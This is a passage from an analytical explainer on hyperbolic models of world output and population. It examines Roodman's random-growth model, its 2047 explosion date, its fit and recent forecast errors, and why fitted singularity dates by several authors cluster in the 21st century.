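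Slow diffusion is a problem for the equations even in the later period. Graber points out that they assume direct and continuous interaction within one population, whereas inventions passed from region to region over long periods. Korotayev estimates that a major innovation took centuries to spread through the system before the Common Era, decades in the second millennium CE and only years by the end of the 19th century. If so, part of the acceleration came from faster communication, but in an equation with a constant c, all of it comes from the number of people.

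## What does Roodman's random-growth model predict, and how well does it fit?

Given a starting population and a few constants, Kremer's and Korotayev's equations each produce a single path, so plagues, wars and lucky inventions appear only as gaps between that path and the data. David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, included randomness in the growth process itself. His paper is dated 15 June 2020 and uses data up to 2019. He posted it to arXiv, a server for research papers, in May 2026 with the 2020 text and estimates.

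### Why a shock does not stay put

Hyperbolic growth magnifies both positive and negative shocks, but it magnifies positive ones far more. The simple hyperbola used earlier, y = 100/(100 − t), reaches 2 in year 50 and 10 in year 90. If an early invention raises y by 10% in year 50, the singularity moves from year 100 to about year 95, and y is 18.3 in year 90, or 83% above the original path. If a plague lowers y by 10% in year 50 instead, y is 6.4 in year 90, or 36% below the original path.

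Most earlier fits ignore the effect of a shock on later dates. Korotayev, like Johansen and Sornette, solved the growth equation and fitted the resulting curve to the data as a function of time. This method treats a plague as an error at one date, with no effect on later dates. Roodman adds that papers of this kind rarely describe their methods precisely and do not seem to produce standard errors.

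Kremer came closer, because in his regression a plague that shrinks the population also lowers the growth predicted for the next period. But the regression assumes the same kind of random error for a ten-year period as for a five-year one. If the equation is right for five years, applying it twice should give the right equation for ten. It doesn't, because the shock in the first five years changes growth in the second five, and the combined error has a different distribution. Roodman calls this an internal inconsistency and thinks it probably leads the model to understate how often extreme outcomes occur, which matters a great deal for dating a take-off.

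### The equation, term by term

Roodman writes Y for GWP in billions of 1990 dollars and lets it change according to

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + σ√(Y·Y^(1+B)) dW

The first term, sY^(1+B), produces the hyperbolic growth of the earlier models. Here it represents the output that society reinvests in people, tools and knowledge.

The second term, δY, is a constant percentage gain or loss. A negative δ represents depreciation, as buildings decay, skills fade and people forget techniques. If δ is negative and B is positive, the first two terms cancel when output equals (−δ/s)^(1/B). Without randomness, output accelerates towards infinity if it starts above that threshold and shrinks towards zero if it starts below.

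The last term adds randomness through W, a Wiener process, which is the continuous version of a random walk. Its changes over separate intervals are independent and average zero, and their variance equals the length of the interval. The same rule applies at every instant, so the model is consistent whatever the gap between observations. This removes the fault in Kremer's regression and suits data in which the first two observations are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine years apart.

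The factor in front of dW sets the size of the shocks. Dividing it by Y gives σY^(B/2), the typical size of a year's shock as a fraction of output, which rises as the economy grows. Roodman chose this form because it makes the equation solvable, and he warns that it may misjudge how random history has been. His preferred estimates imply typical annual shocks of about 0.5% in 10,000 BCE, 7% in 1980 and 10% in 2019. In his data, annual growth between 1950 and 2019 stayed between −0.7% and 7.3%, so the modern world economy has been much steadier than the fitted equation implies.

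### Explosion as arrival at zero

The equation becomes easier to handle after the same change of variable that solved the version without shocks, X = Y^(−B), which reaches zero when output becomes infinite. With shocks, the ordinary chain rule no longer works, because equal random moves up and down in Y do not produce equal moves in Y^(−B). The mathematician Kiyosi Itô found the necessary correction in the 20th century, and with it Roodman's equation becomes

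dX = (c − δBX)dt + σB√X dW

c = −sB + ½σ²B(B + 1)

The first part of c is the steady fall of the earlier solution. The second part, Itô's correction, slows that fall by about 11% in the preferred fit, so shocks slightly delay the typical explosion. Without shocks, the same constants would put it at about 2045 rather than 2047.

William Feller solved this equation for X in 1951, and economists now use it to model interest rates, calling it the Cox–Ingersoll–Ross model. Because the solution is an explicit formula, Roodman can calculate the probability of any later level of output from an earlier one without simulating paths. He can also calculate the probability that X hits zero by a given date, which is the probability that output has exploded by then.

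The formula depends on what happens when a path reaches zero. In one version the path stays there and output remains infinite, while in another it bounces off and output becomes finite again. Bouncing requires an upward push at zero, but the fitted drift is downward. The version without a bounce also fits every GWP sample better.

In the preferred fit, X fell from about 0.77 in 10,000 BCE to 0.0021 in 2019, which is 99.7% of the way to zero, where output becomes infinite. At the fitted speed of 0.000072 a year, X would reach zero about 28 years after 2019.

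### One variable in place of many

Economists normally explain output by several inputs. Roodman's fuller model uses technology, capital, population and human capital (people's skills), and lets output feed back into all four. In a simple example, an economy starts with one unit of each input and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, reinvestment adds one unit to each input. Doubling capital, population and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. Reinvestment also quadruples, adding four units to each input and taking each from 2 to 6. Each input has tripled, so output rises ninefold to 36. Growth speeds up even though society invests the same share of its output throughout.

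Standard growth models in the tradition of Robert Solow don't produce this acceleration because technology and labour are set to grow at fixed rates, regardless of output. In Roodman's fuller model, no input grows at a fixed rate, and steady growth is almost impossible.

The fuller model has no general solution, and the timing of its explosion is extremely sensitive to starting values. In one simulation, population starts at 1 and the other inputs at 0.03117, and output explodes around the year 1800. Lowering the second number by about 0.3%, to 0.03107, leaves the economy permanently in a poverty trap. Roodman replaces this deterministic but practically unpredictable system with a random one that has a known solution. He also shows that when several inputs explode, they do so on the same date, and that each comes to follow its own single-variable equation.

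This second argument works well for an economy near its explosion but poorly for one far from it. For most of the past 12,000 years, population and income per person limited each other's growth, and modeling this takes at least two variables. Roodman accepts that a single-variable model may fail to reproduce both the long stagnation and the recent take-off.

The fuller model gives B an economic meaning. Under some standard assumptions, Roodman converts it into a measure of how past technical advances affect the return on further investment in technology. The measure is positive if past advances make new ones easier and negative if they make them harder. A B of 0.55 converts to 0.20, with a standard error of 0.18, so the return has been roughly constant over the long run. From American data for 1930 to 2015 he gets −3.0, which means advances became much harder. Under the same assumptions,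 −3.0 corresponds to a B of about 0.15, which would make growth accelerate much more slowly but still lead to a singularity.

### A contest between two methods

Roodman estimates the constants by maximum likelihood. He calculates the probability of each figure in the series given the one before, and chooses the constants that make the whole series most probable. To measure how much this improves on Kremer's least squares, he tests both methods on artificial histories whose true constants he knows.

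He generated the histories from his own equation, with B set at 0.552 and output starting at $1.6 billion, its level in 10,000 BCE. The main text gives the number of histories as 10,000, but a footnote gives it as 1,000. Each history ran until output reached $100 trillion or 25,000 years had passed. From each he took 36 observations with the same relative spacing as in the real data. He discarded histories in which output ended lower than it began, because both methods tend to fail on them.

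The estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.136 with least squares and 0.05 with maximum likelihood. The least squares estimates were too high by 0.019 on average, while the maximum likelihood estimates had almost no bias. Maximum likelihood failed to find an answer in 2.9% of cases, compared with 1.2% for least squares.

This is a large gain in precision, but it depends on history having followed Roodman's equation. Roodman acknowledges that he generated the artificial histories from that equation, and that statistical theory guarantees maximum likelihood does well when its assumptions are true. If real shocks behave differently, the standard errors of his estimates are probably too small.

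### Four samples and four dates

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the GWP series. Two start in 1 million BCE and two in 10,000 BCE. In each pair, one version uses annual figures after 1950 and the other uses one figure per decade, plus 2019. The last column shows each fit's estimate of the chance that an economy starting at the first observation would never explode.

| Sample | Observations | B (standard error) | Median explosion year (standard error) | Chance of no explosion from the start |
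|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, annual after 1950 | 100 | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 (9) | 98% |
| From 1 million BCE, by decade after 1950 | 38 | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 (7) | 61% |
| From 10,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 97 | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 (14) | 15% |
| From 10,000 BCE, by decade after 1950 (preferred) | 35 | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8) | about 1 in 6 billion |

Roodman "mildly" prefers the last sample for two reasons. First, he doubts that the same constants apply before and after language emerged, which he places 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. Before people could talk, a new technique may have spread no faster than the descendants of its inventor. Second, annual data include short-run ups and downs that soon reverse, and these can distort the model's estimates of long-run growth. He expects this to pull B down, and B is lower with annual data in both pairs.

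These are sensible reasons, but the choice matters more than the standard errors suggest. The four medians span 32 years. The 95% range for the preferred fit, 16 years either side of 2047, excludes the 2073 obtained by adding the annual figures.

According to the first row, a species starting with the output of 1 million BCE had a 98% chance of never taking off. When Roodman simulated 99 such histories, only one exploded. He offers two explanations. One is that the model is roughly right and humanity was lucky, in which case only lucky species would be around to study the question. The other is that the model leaves out too much. He is certain that the model is incomplete, and his doubts about the period before language also support this explanation.

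Roodman clearly rejects purely exponential growth in every sample. When he set s to zero, which removes the hyperbolic term, the fit became so much worse that the p-value rounds to zero. He tested no other alternative, such as a double exponential like Ronald Lee's.

### Is explosion inevitable?

Starting from output in 2019, the preferred fit of Roodman's model gives a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that the economy never explodes to infinity. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make such an explosion possible rather than certain.

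The number is so small because output in this model must eventually either become infinite or decay to nothing, and it is already far above the threshold between the two. That threshold is about $69 million a year in the preferred fit, while output in 2019 was $73.6 trillion, roughly a million times higher. Output could avoid exploding only if an unbroken run of ordinary bad luck wiped out nearly all the growth since the Stone Age. The model leaves out sudden catastrophes, resource limits and falling fertility, so the figure of 1 in 10⁶⁹ reflects the equation and shouldn't be taken as a real-world probability.

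Even the threshold is very uncertain. The estimated depreciation rate is 0.0034% a year, with a standard error nearly four times as large, so the data are consistent with no depreciation.

The date of the explosion also varies from path to path. With the constants held at their preferred estimates, about 90% of paths starting from 2019 explode between 2040 and 2059. The dates vary far more for paths starting from 10,000 BCE. The median path explodes in 1527, but the standard error of that date is more than 3,000 years. Of twenty simulated histories Roodman plotted, one explodes by 3000 BCE and others still have not exploded by 5000 CE.

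### What happens if the data are wrong?

Because the ancient figures are so uncertain, Roodman repeated the preferred fit with altered data. He first divided every GWP figure by a factor that shrinks from about 2.7 for 10,000 BCE to about 1.01 for recent years. This lowered B from 0.55 to 0.49 and moved the median explosion year from 2047 to 2050. Multiplying by the same factors instead raised B to 0.62 and moved the median year to 2043.

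The model therefore tolerates large errors in the ancient figures if they all go in the same direction and fade smoothly. This is a fairly gentle test, because it doesn't cover an error in a single period, such as the disputed population total for 1800, and it hardly changes the recent figures, which mostly determine when any hyperbola reaches its singularity.

Roodman also fit his model to De Long's GWP series, which uses different guesses about ancient incomes. That series ends in 2000, so he cut his own at the same year. De Long's series gave a B of 0.52 and a median explosion year of 2022, compared with 0.60 and 2031 for Roodman's shortened series.

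With data to 2000, Roodman's model predicts a median explosion date of 2031, which was then 31 years away. Extending the data to 2019 moves the median to 2047, 28 years away, so the predicted explosion came only three years closer in 19 years.

### Population and income per person

Roodman also applied the model to three other series from 10,000 BCE onwards, though he thinks it suits them less well. One is income per person in France. He uses France to represent the most advanced economies because it was close to that level in both Roman and modern times and has good wage records from 1280.

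| Series | B (standard error) | Median explosion, starting from the first observation | Median explosion, starting from the last observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWP | 0.55 (0.05) | 1527 | 2047 |
| World population | 0.56 (0.07) | 1831 | 2175 |
| World income per person | 1.70 (0.34) | 6822 BCE | 2028 |
| French income per person | 0.95 (0.26) | 6674 BCE | 2065 |

The model fits income per person poorly. In both fits, the typical history reaches infinite income before 6600 BCE, thousands of years before the first cities. Matching the sudden rise in incomes of the last few centuries requires a large B, but with a large B the model can't keep incomes flat for the ten thousand years before that. Roodman gives a reason to expect a poor fit. People reinvest output in the things that produce more output, but they don't reinvest income per person this way. It is the ratio of output to population,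 and those two quantities affect each other.

For population, Roodman's estimate of B is about half of Kremer's 1.03. Least squares overestimated B by only 0.019 in the artificial histories, so its bias can't explain a gap of nearly 0.5. The two estimates use different data (Kremer's run from 1 million BCE to 1990) and different assumptions about shocks. In Roodman's equation, shocks tend to be larger when the population is larger, which makes the rapid growth of the 20th century weaker evidence for a strong scale effect.

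The population date is later because the series includes the slowdown since the 1960s, but the fit does not describe that slowdown. At the population of 2019, the fit implies growth of about 1.2% a year, close to the actual 1.1%. At the population of 1968, it implies about 0.8%, when actual growth was 2.1%. The match in 2019 is a coincidence, because the fitted rate had been rising while the actual rate halved. For population to explode in 2175 as forecast, its growth rate would have to start rising again.

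### Too fast, then too slow

When 10,000 histories simulated from 10,000 BCE are ranked by output on each date, actual GWP mostly lies between the 40th and 60th percentiles. The fit looks excellent, but Roodman had already used the actual series to choose the model's constants, and the simulated histories differ so much in timing that being near the middle is not a demanding standard.

He therefore ran a stricter check on each step. For every observation, he calculated its percentile in the distribution the model predicted from the previous observation. If the model were right, these percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a high percentile would be equally likely after a high or a low one.

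The two fits with annual data fail the first test. The two with one figure per decade pass, though Roodman suspects they pass only because the samples are small. All four fail the second. In the preferred fit, the percentiles rise through 1820, 1870 and 1913, and from 1960 each is lower than the one before.

A simpler comparison, in the table below, shows the same pattern. The middle column gives the annual growth that the model predicts from output at the start of each period, using the preferred constants and leaving out shocks. The last column gives the growth that followed in Roodman's data.

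| Period | Growth implied by the fit | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1913–1940 | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| 1940–1950 | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| 1950–1960 | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| 1960–1970 | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 1970–1980 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| 2000–2010 | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.6% |

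Output grew faster than the fit implies in every period until 1980, except the 1940s. Since then it has grown more slowly than the fit implies, and the gap has widened. The implied growth rate rises every decade because output rises, while actual growth has stayed between 3% and 4%.

These figures rely on hindsight because the model's constants are fitted to the whole series. Roodman's last test avoids this by predicting each observation from a fit to earlier data only. When the model is fitted to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820, $741 billion, falls at the 95th percentile of its predictions. The observations for 1870 and 1913 are also above the 90th percentile, even though by then the fit includes the start of industrial growth. Roodman describes the observations since 1960 as low, and in his plain-language account he singles out the four from 1990 to 2019.

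Roodman concludes that 19th-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history would suggest. The model therefore fits poorly in the last two hundred years, which have the best data and most of the growth. The fast growth of the industrial era raises the fitted curve and the later, steadier growth lowers it, so the two errors partly offset each other and the estimate of 0.55 describes neither period well.

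### The first seven years of the forecast

Seven years of output can now be compared with the forecast. On a smooth path that explodes in 2047 with a B of 0.55, output is proportional to 1/(2047 − t)^1.81. Between 2019 and 2026 the time remaining falls from 28 years to 21, so output should grow by a factor of (28/21)^1.81, or about 1.68, which is an average of 7.7% a year.

World output actually grew by roughly 3% a year over this period, including the pandemic slump of 2020 and the rebound. In total it rose by between a fifth and a quarter, which the smooth path would have reached in 2022.

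This shortfall is mildly surprising under the model, whose fitted shocks are so large that about 15% of simulated paths from 2019 grew this slowly or more slowly by 2026. We can't reject the model on these seven years alone, partly because it predicts a much more erratic world economy than the one we have. The shortfall is stronger evidence against the model as a continuation of the trend in the table, where growth has been below the implied rate for four periods in a row.

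### Should anyone forecast with it?

The model's recent forecasts are poor mainly because it predicts growth from the size of the economy alone, not from its recent growth rate. At 2019's level of output, the preferred constants imply growth of about 7% a year, so the forecast starts at roughly twice the actual rate.

Correcting this delays the predicted singularity by decades. On a smooth hyperbola, the time left before the singularity is 1 divided by B times the current growth rate. With a B of 0.55 and growth of 7.1%, that is about 26 years. If growth starts at 3.5%, closer to its recent average, it is 52 years, which puts the singularity in about 2071. If growth starts at 2%, which is more typical of the richest economies, it is 91 years, or about 2110. These dates keep Roodman's scale effect and change only the starting growth rate, so a reader who accepts his account of the long run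 could still reasonably expect the singularity decades later than 2047. They are not necessarily better forecasts, however, since recent growth might be unusually slow.

A more basic objection is that the process behind the acceleration may have stopped. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Roodman's colleague Tom Davidson notes that GWP growth accelerated greatly over 10,000 years, while income per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. He thinks one theory can explain both facts. Over those 10,000 years, rising output increased the stocks of labour, capital and technology, which together raised output further. The demographic transition broke part of this loop because richer people began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer increased the population.

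If this is right, Roodman's B mostly measures how strong the loop was while it was complete, and a forecast from 2019 assumes that the loop is still complete. It could become complete again if output could once more produce workers. Davidson asks whether advanced AI could have this effect and cause what he calls explosive growth (more than 30% a year). Roodman's model can't be used to estimate when such a change would happen, because it treats the loop as complete throughout.

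Roodman agrees that population growth is the most plausible source of steady growth in income per person, but points out that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while income per person kept growing at much the same pace. Steady growth is therefore a puzzle too, and he thinks it could be a temporary departure from acceleration. The American figures are weak evidence, though. Ideas cross borders, so the number of researchers in the world matters more than the number of Americans, and researchers can multiply faster than the population if a growing share of people go into research.

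The post *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* uses the model to estimate when AI powerful enough to transform the economy will arrive. It advises against treating the resulting dates as predictions, because other methods draw on more relevant information. It instead recommends the model as a reply to anyone who thinks that a dramatic acceleration would be out of line with history. The evidence supports that use much better than it supports a date because, whether the explosion comes in 2047, 2110 or never, growth did speed up enormously between 10,000 BCE and the 20th century.

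## Why do the fitted singularity dates fall in the 21st century?

Roodman's 2047 is one of many singularity dates in this century, although the others come from different data and methods, and some don't involve population or output. Panov's *Scaling law of the biological evolution* (2005) starts from a list of turning points in the history of life. Korotayev's *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018) refits that list and a similar one by Theodore Modis, which the futurist Ray Kurzweil made famous.

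| Author | Series | Last observation | Method | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population from year 1 | 1958 | Least squares | 2027 ± 5.5 |
| Korotayev and Malkov | Population from year 1 | 1973 | Simple hyperbola | 2014 |
| Korotayev and Malkov | GWP from year 1 | 1973 | Quadratic hyperbola | 2006 |
| Johansen and Sornette | Population from year 0 | 1998 | Power of the time remaining | 2078 |
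| Johansen and Sornette | Population from year 0 | 1998 | The same, with oscillations | 2056 |
| Johansen and Sornette | Dow Jones share index from 1790 | 1999 | Power law with oscillations | 2053 |
| Roodman | GWP from 10,000 BCE | 2019 | Maximum likelihood, with shocks | 2047 (standard error 8) |
| Roodman | Population from 10,000 BCE | 2019 | Maximum likelihood, with shocks | 2175 (standard error 48) |
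| Panov | 19 milestones over 4 billion years | 1950 | Shrinking intervals | 2004 ± 15 |
| Korotayev | Panov's milestones | 1991 | Least squares | 2027 |
| Korotayev | Modis's 27 milestones over 10 billion years | 1995 | Least squares | 2029 |

Ten of these eleven dates fall in the 21st century. Those ten are also between 28 and 80 years after the last observation in their series, which may help explain why the fits produce these dates.

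### The years remaining

On a hyperbolic curve, the current growth rate and the scale effect B are enough to fix the time left before the singularity. The growth rate, g, equals s·y^B, and the solution of the growth equation was

y^(−B) = sB(t_c − t)

Turning both sides upside down and multiplying by s gives

g = 1/[B(t_c − t)]

and therefore

t_c − t = 1/(B·g)

The constant s and the size y have both dropped out, so the relation holds equally for a population of four million or four billion. Von Foerster and colleagues gave the same relation for their curve, with the annual growth rate equal to 0.99 divided by the years remaining until the singularity.

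| Growth per year | Years remaining if B = 1 | Years remaining if B = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,818 |
| 1% | 100 | 182 |
| 2% | 50 | 91 |
| 3% | 33 | 61 |
| 5% | 20 | 36 |

In 1960 the doomsday curve was 67 years from its singularity, so it was growing by 1.5% a year. According to Kremer's figures, population actually grew by 1.8% a year in the 1950s. Applying the formula to that rate, instead of fitting two thousand years of data, would have given a doomsday date of about 2010.

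Roodman's fit, with B at 0.55, puts the singularity 28 years after 2019, which likewise implies growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019. Growth of 3%, closer to the actual rate, would put the singularity about 60 years after 2019.

Growth rates at the time of the fits explain most of the clustering. The fits in the table date from 1960 to 2020, when population was growing by 1% to 2% a year and output mostly by 3% to 5%. With B near 1 for population and near 0.5 for output, those rates put the singularity about 40 to 100 years after the fit. A fit made in that period was therefore likely to give a date in the 21st century.

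### A date that should stand still

If growth is hyperbolic, the growth rate rises just fast enough to keep t_c fixed, so after ten years the singularity is ten years closer. One can test this by calculating t_c at different times and checking whether it changes.

The table does this for world population with B = 1. The dates up to 1960 come from Kremer's population figures at the start and end of each period. The 1970 growth rate is the 2.1% peak that Johansen and Sornette report. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* gives roughly 1.2% for the start of the 2000s, and Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives 0.83% for 2026, both from United Nations data.

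| Period | Growth per year | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| 1000–500 BCE | 0.14% | about 1 CE |
| 400–600 | 0.03% | about 4400 |
| 1000–1100 | 0.19% | about 1580 |
| 1500–1600 | 0.25% | about 1950 |
| 1600–1700 | 0.11% | about 2540 |
| 1700–1800 | 0.39% | about 2010 |
| 1800–1900 | 0.59% | about 2024 |
| 1900–1950 | 0.87% | about 2041 |
| 1950–1960 | 1.82% | about 2010 |
| 1970 | 2.1% | about 2018 |
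| 2000 | 1.2% | about 2083 |
| 2026 | 0.83% | about 2146 |

Between 1700 and 1970 the population growth rate rose more than fivefold, yet the predicted singularity date stayed between 2010 and 2041. Exponential growth could not produce this pattern, and the pattern is the best evidence in the population figures for a simple hyperbola. Before 1700 the predicted date varies by centuries or millennia. Some of this variation must come from errors in the data, but the older figures still give little support to any particular date.

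After 1970 the predicted date recedes by 128 years over the next 56 years, or more than two years for every year that passes. Rounding affects the exact figures (growth of 1.3% in 2000 would give 2077 instead of 2083) but not the direction. *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) puts the peak in population growth in 1963, which would mean the date started receding a few years earlier.

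The speed at which the date moves also shows what kind of growth has replaced the hyperbola. Under exponential growth the rate is constant, so the number of years remaining stays the same and the date recedes by one year per year. If the date recedes more slowly, the growth rate is still rising, though not fast enough for the chosen B, and if it recedes faster, the growth rate is falling. The date will be about 2246 if growth drops to 0.5% by 2046, as the UN projects, and there will be no date once population stops growing.

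The singularity date implied by output has also moved later, but less sharply. With B at 0.55, growth of 5.0% a year in the 1960s implied a date of about 2001, and growth of 3.6% a year in the 2010s implied about 2065. The date moved 64 years later in about 50 years, a little faster than it would have under exponential growth.

The choice of B affects the result of this test before 1970 but not after. With B = 0.5, the predicted date moves from about 2270 using 18th-century population figures to about 2065 using those for the 1950s, so B = 1 fits that period much better. After 1970, no positive B keeps the date constant, because every hyperbola requires a rising growth rate and the actual rate fell.

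### How much of the date comes from the method?

A fitted singularity date must lie after the last observation, because the curve is infinite at t_c and has no sensible value beyond it. A fit to data ending in 1958, for example, could not have put the singularity in 1950. Fast recent growth also makes distant dates unlikely. If population was growing by 2% a year at the end of the data and B is about 1, a curve that follows the latest figures closely can't put the singularity much more than 50 years later.

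The recent figures also largely determine the fitted date, as they did Korotayev's R² values. Adding two observations, for 2010 and 2019, moved Roodman's median explosion date from 2031 to 2047.

The long history affects the date mainly through B. Growth of 2% a year with a B of 0.1 would put the singularity 500 years away, and with a B of zero there would be none. Estimating B takes centuries of data, because it depends on how growth changed as population or output became much larger. The old figures therefore help to show that growth used to accelerate strongly, and given that acceleration, the modern growth rate mostly determines the date.

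### Could Charlemagne have predicted doomsday?

Von Foerster and colleagues claimed that their doomsday date was stable. They wrote that Charlemagne, using their equation and the evidence of his own time, could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30. They called the calculations simple but did not show them.

They may have meant that each ruler would know the equation and its fitted constants, K and k. A single population count then gives the date, and because k is close to 1, a 25% error in the count becomes an error of about 25% in the years remaining. The claimed margins look much like this. Charlemagne's 300 years are 24% of the time between his coronation in 800 and 2027, and Elizabeth's 110 years are 26% of the time left in 1600. Napoleon's 30 years are about 14%. But the constants come from a fit to data up to the 20th century,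 so anyone who has them already almost knows the date.

A fairer test gives the rulers only the form of the equation, with B = 1, and has them estimate the other parameters from earlier population growth. Using Kremer's figures for growth between 400 and 600, Charlemagne would have predicted a singularity in about 4400, far later than the 21st century. Even growth over the whole first millennium, which ended nearly two centuries after his death, gives a date of about 2790.

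Elizabeth's result depends on which period she uses. Growth in the 16th century gives a date of about 1950, within the claimed margin, but growth over the previous five centuries gives about 2330. Napoleon does best, since 18th-century growth gives 2010, but replacing Kremer's total for 1800 with Federico and Tena-Junguito's higher one moves his date to the 1950s.

None of these rulers could have had the figures anyway. Charlemagne could not have known how many people lived in China, let alone in the Americas.

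### Johansen and Sornette's common date

Four decades after the doomsday paper, the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette looked for a singularity in population, economic and financial data. They used 18 UN figures for world population between the year 0 and 1998, De Long's GWP series, and six share indices. The two longest indices were the Dow Jones, extended back to 1790, and the Standard & Poor's, from 1871. The other four covered Latin America, Europe, the developed markets outside North America, and the world. Johansen and Sornette concluded that population and the economy share a singularity in 2052 ± 10.

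The support for that common date is uneven. Johansen and Sornette never estimated a date for GWP. They drew it against the time remaining to 2040, 2050 and 2060, and judged that a power law described it quite satisfactorily. They also took the logarithm of output before looking for a power law, and did the same for the share indices, to reduce the effect of inflation. If the logarithm of output follows a hyperbola, output itself grows faster than any hyperbola, so this is a different claim from the one that Roodman or Korotayev tests. (The exponents that Yakovenko quotes for population are apparently theirs for the world share index.)

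When they let the fit choose a date for population, a plain power law gave 2078, with population proportional to 1/(t_c − t)^1.9. They then added a wave around the curve:

N = (t_c − t)^z·[b + c·cos(ω·log(t_c − t) + φ)]

Here z is negative and produces the singularity, b sets the height of the curve, and c, ω and φ set the size, frequency and position of the wave. Because the wave depends on the logarithm of the time remaining, its cycles get shorter as the singularity approaches. In Johansen and Sornette's best fit, the time remaining shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 from one crest to the next, so a crest 400 years before the singularity would be followed by crests about 148 and 55 years before it. They had already seen such waves in stock markets before crashes and in materials about to break.

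The wave cut the typical error from about 110 million people to 30 million and moved the date earlier, to 2056. It also raised the number of fitted parameters from four to seven, for only 18 observations. The wave completes about three and a half cycles between the year 0 and 1998, so there are roughly five observations per cycle, and many of the older ones were produced by smoothing. A second solution to the same fit gave 2079.

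As a check, they subtracted the fitted trend, looked for a regular rhythm in what was left, and found a clear one in seven of eight versions of the data. This support is weaker than it sounds because both the trend and the scale on which the rhythm looks regular depend on a date taken from the fit that included the wave.

They obtained the eight versions by dropping or adding a few observations. Leaving out the oldest figures moved the date by three years at most, but leaving out the newest moved it much further:

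| Population data ending in | Fitted date |
|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 |
| 1980 | 2043 |
| 1990 | 2043 |
| 1998 | 2056 |
| October 1999 | 2062 |

Johansen and Sornette treated the 2034 result as discrepant and took 2052 ± 10 as the range of the other seven. They read the variation as uncertainty about a fixed date. But when the fits are ordered by their last observation, the predicted date appears to move steadily later, by 28 years as the data extend by just under 30. Exponential growth would produce about the same shift. The fitted curve was also growing too fast by the end of the data. With a date of 2056 and an exponent of 1.39, the trend grows by 2.4% a year in 1998, and the wave can lower this by no more than about 0.9 percentage points, while actual growth was close to 1.2%.

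For the Dow Jones, they used a more elaborate wave whose frequency can change over time. Many sets of parameters fitted about equally well, so they kept only the five whose parameters resembled those from earlier studies of crashes. The best three have typical errors that differ by less than 0.3%, but they put the singularity in 2053, 2046 and 2067. Choosing 2053 because it has the smallest error makes the agreement with population look closer than it is. Plain power laws gave 2068 for the Dow Jones and 2067 for the Standard & Poor's index.

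The Dow Jones fit also implied that the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020. It first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024. This was a respectable forecast for one made around 2000, but the index reached both levels late, as one would expect if the fitted acceleration was too strong.

Johansen and Sornette had a theoretical reason to expect population and the economy to share a singularity date. Suppose population is constant, technology A grows at a rate proportional to A^θ·K^β, and capital K grows with output. Technology alone would reach a singularity only if θ were above 1, which means that each advance speeds up the next. When technology and capital speed up each other's growth, both become infinite on the same date if θ + β exceeds 1. This happens with θ at 0.5 and β at 0.75, for example, although technology alone would not reach a singularity.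 The model shows that population and the economy could share a date, but it doesn't establish that they do.

They compared the singularity to a phase transition, such as water turning to steam, in which the equations for the old state break down as a new one begins. They did not expect anything to become infinite. Real transitions are never perfectly abrupt, because friction and the system's limited size smooth them. Population growth had peaked in 1970, about 80 years before the date they predicted. Because 80 years is only 4% of the two thousand years they had studied, they took the slowdown as a sign that humanity had entered the transition. They imagined several outcomes, including ecological collapse, a society that values knowledge over material wealth, and the settlement of other planets, followed centuries later by another singularity.

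This interpretation was reasonable about the broad pattern, since growth did change character, but it makes the date much less meaningful. If the old regime ended around 1970, figures from the 1980s and 1990s belong to the new one. Johansen and Sornette nevertheless used them to estimate when the old regime's curve becomes infinite, and those figures moved the date from 2034 to 2062. It is also unclear what anyone should observe in 2052 if the transition may begin 80 years early and take an unspecified time to finish.

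### Dates from evolutionary milestones

Panov's list runs from the origin of life to the information revolution of 1950, including the extinction of the dinosaurs, the first stone tools, farming, cities and printing. On average, each interval between these turning points is 2.67 times shorter than the one before. Like the shrinking doubling times of a hyperbola, such intervals add up to a finite total, and in Panov's fit the series ends in 2004 ± 15 years.

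Korotayev instead divided one year by the number of years to the next milestone, which gives a rate of milestones per year, and fitted a hyperbola to the rates. Panov's list then gave a singularity in 2027 rather than 2004. Modis's list gave 2029, with a rate of about 2.05 divided by the years remaining until then. Both fits had an R² of 0.999.

An obvious objection is that people choose the milestones by hand. Panov says there is "no exact method to select biospheric revolutions" and warns against using the pattern for serious predictions far into the future. Korotayev also had serious doubts about the selection and dating, but he changed his mind because Modis and Panov, working independently and with no sources in common, produced nearly identical curves that also resembled the 1960 population curve.

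However, independent authors can share a habit of dividing recent history more finely, since most people know more about recent events. A list with about the same number of entries for each tenfold stretch of time before the present will always produce a hyperbola with a singularity near the time of writing. Modis's 27 entries run from 10 billion to 5 years ago, or about three for each factor of ten. Lists can produce this pattern even if they disagree about the events. Modis dates the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs to 54.6 million years ago, while Panov dates their extinction to 66 million years ago. An R² of 0.999 is also easy to reach when the data span so many powers of ten, since typical errors of 25% in the rates would barely lower it.

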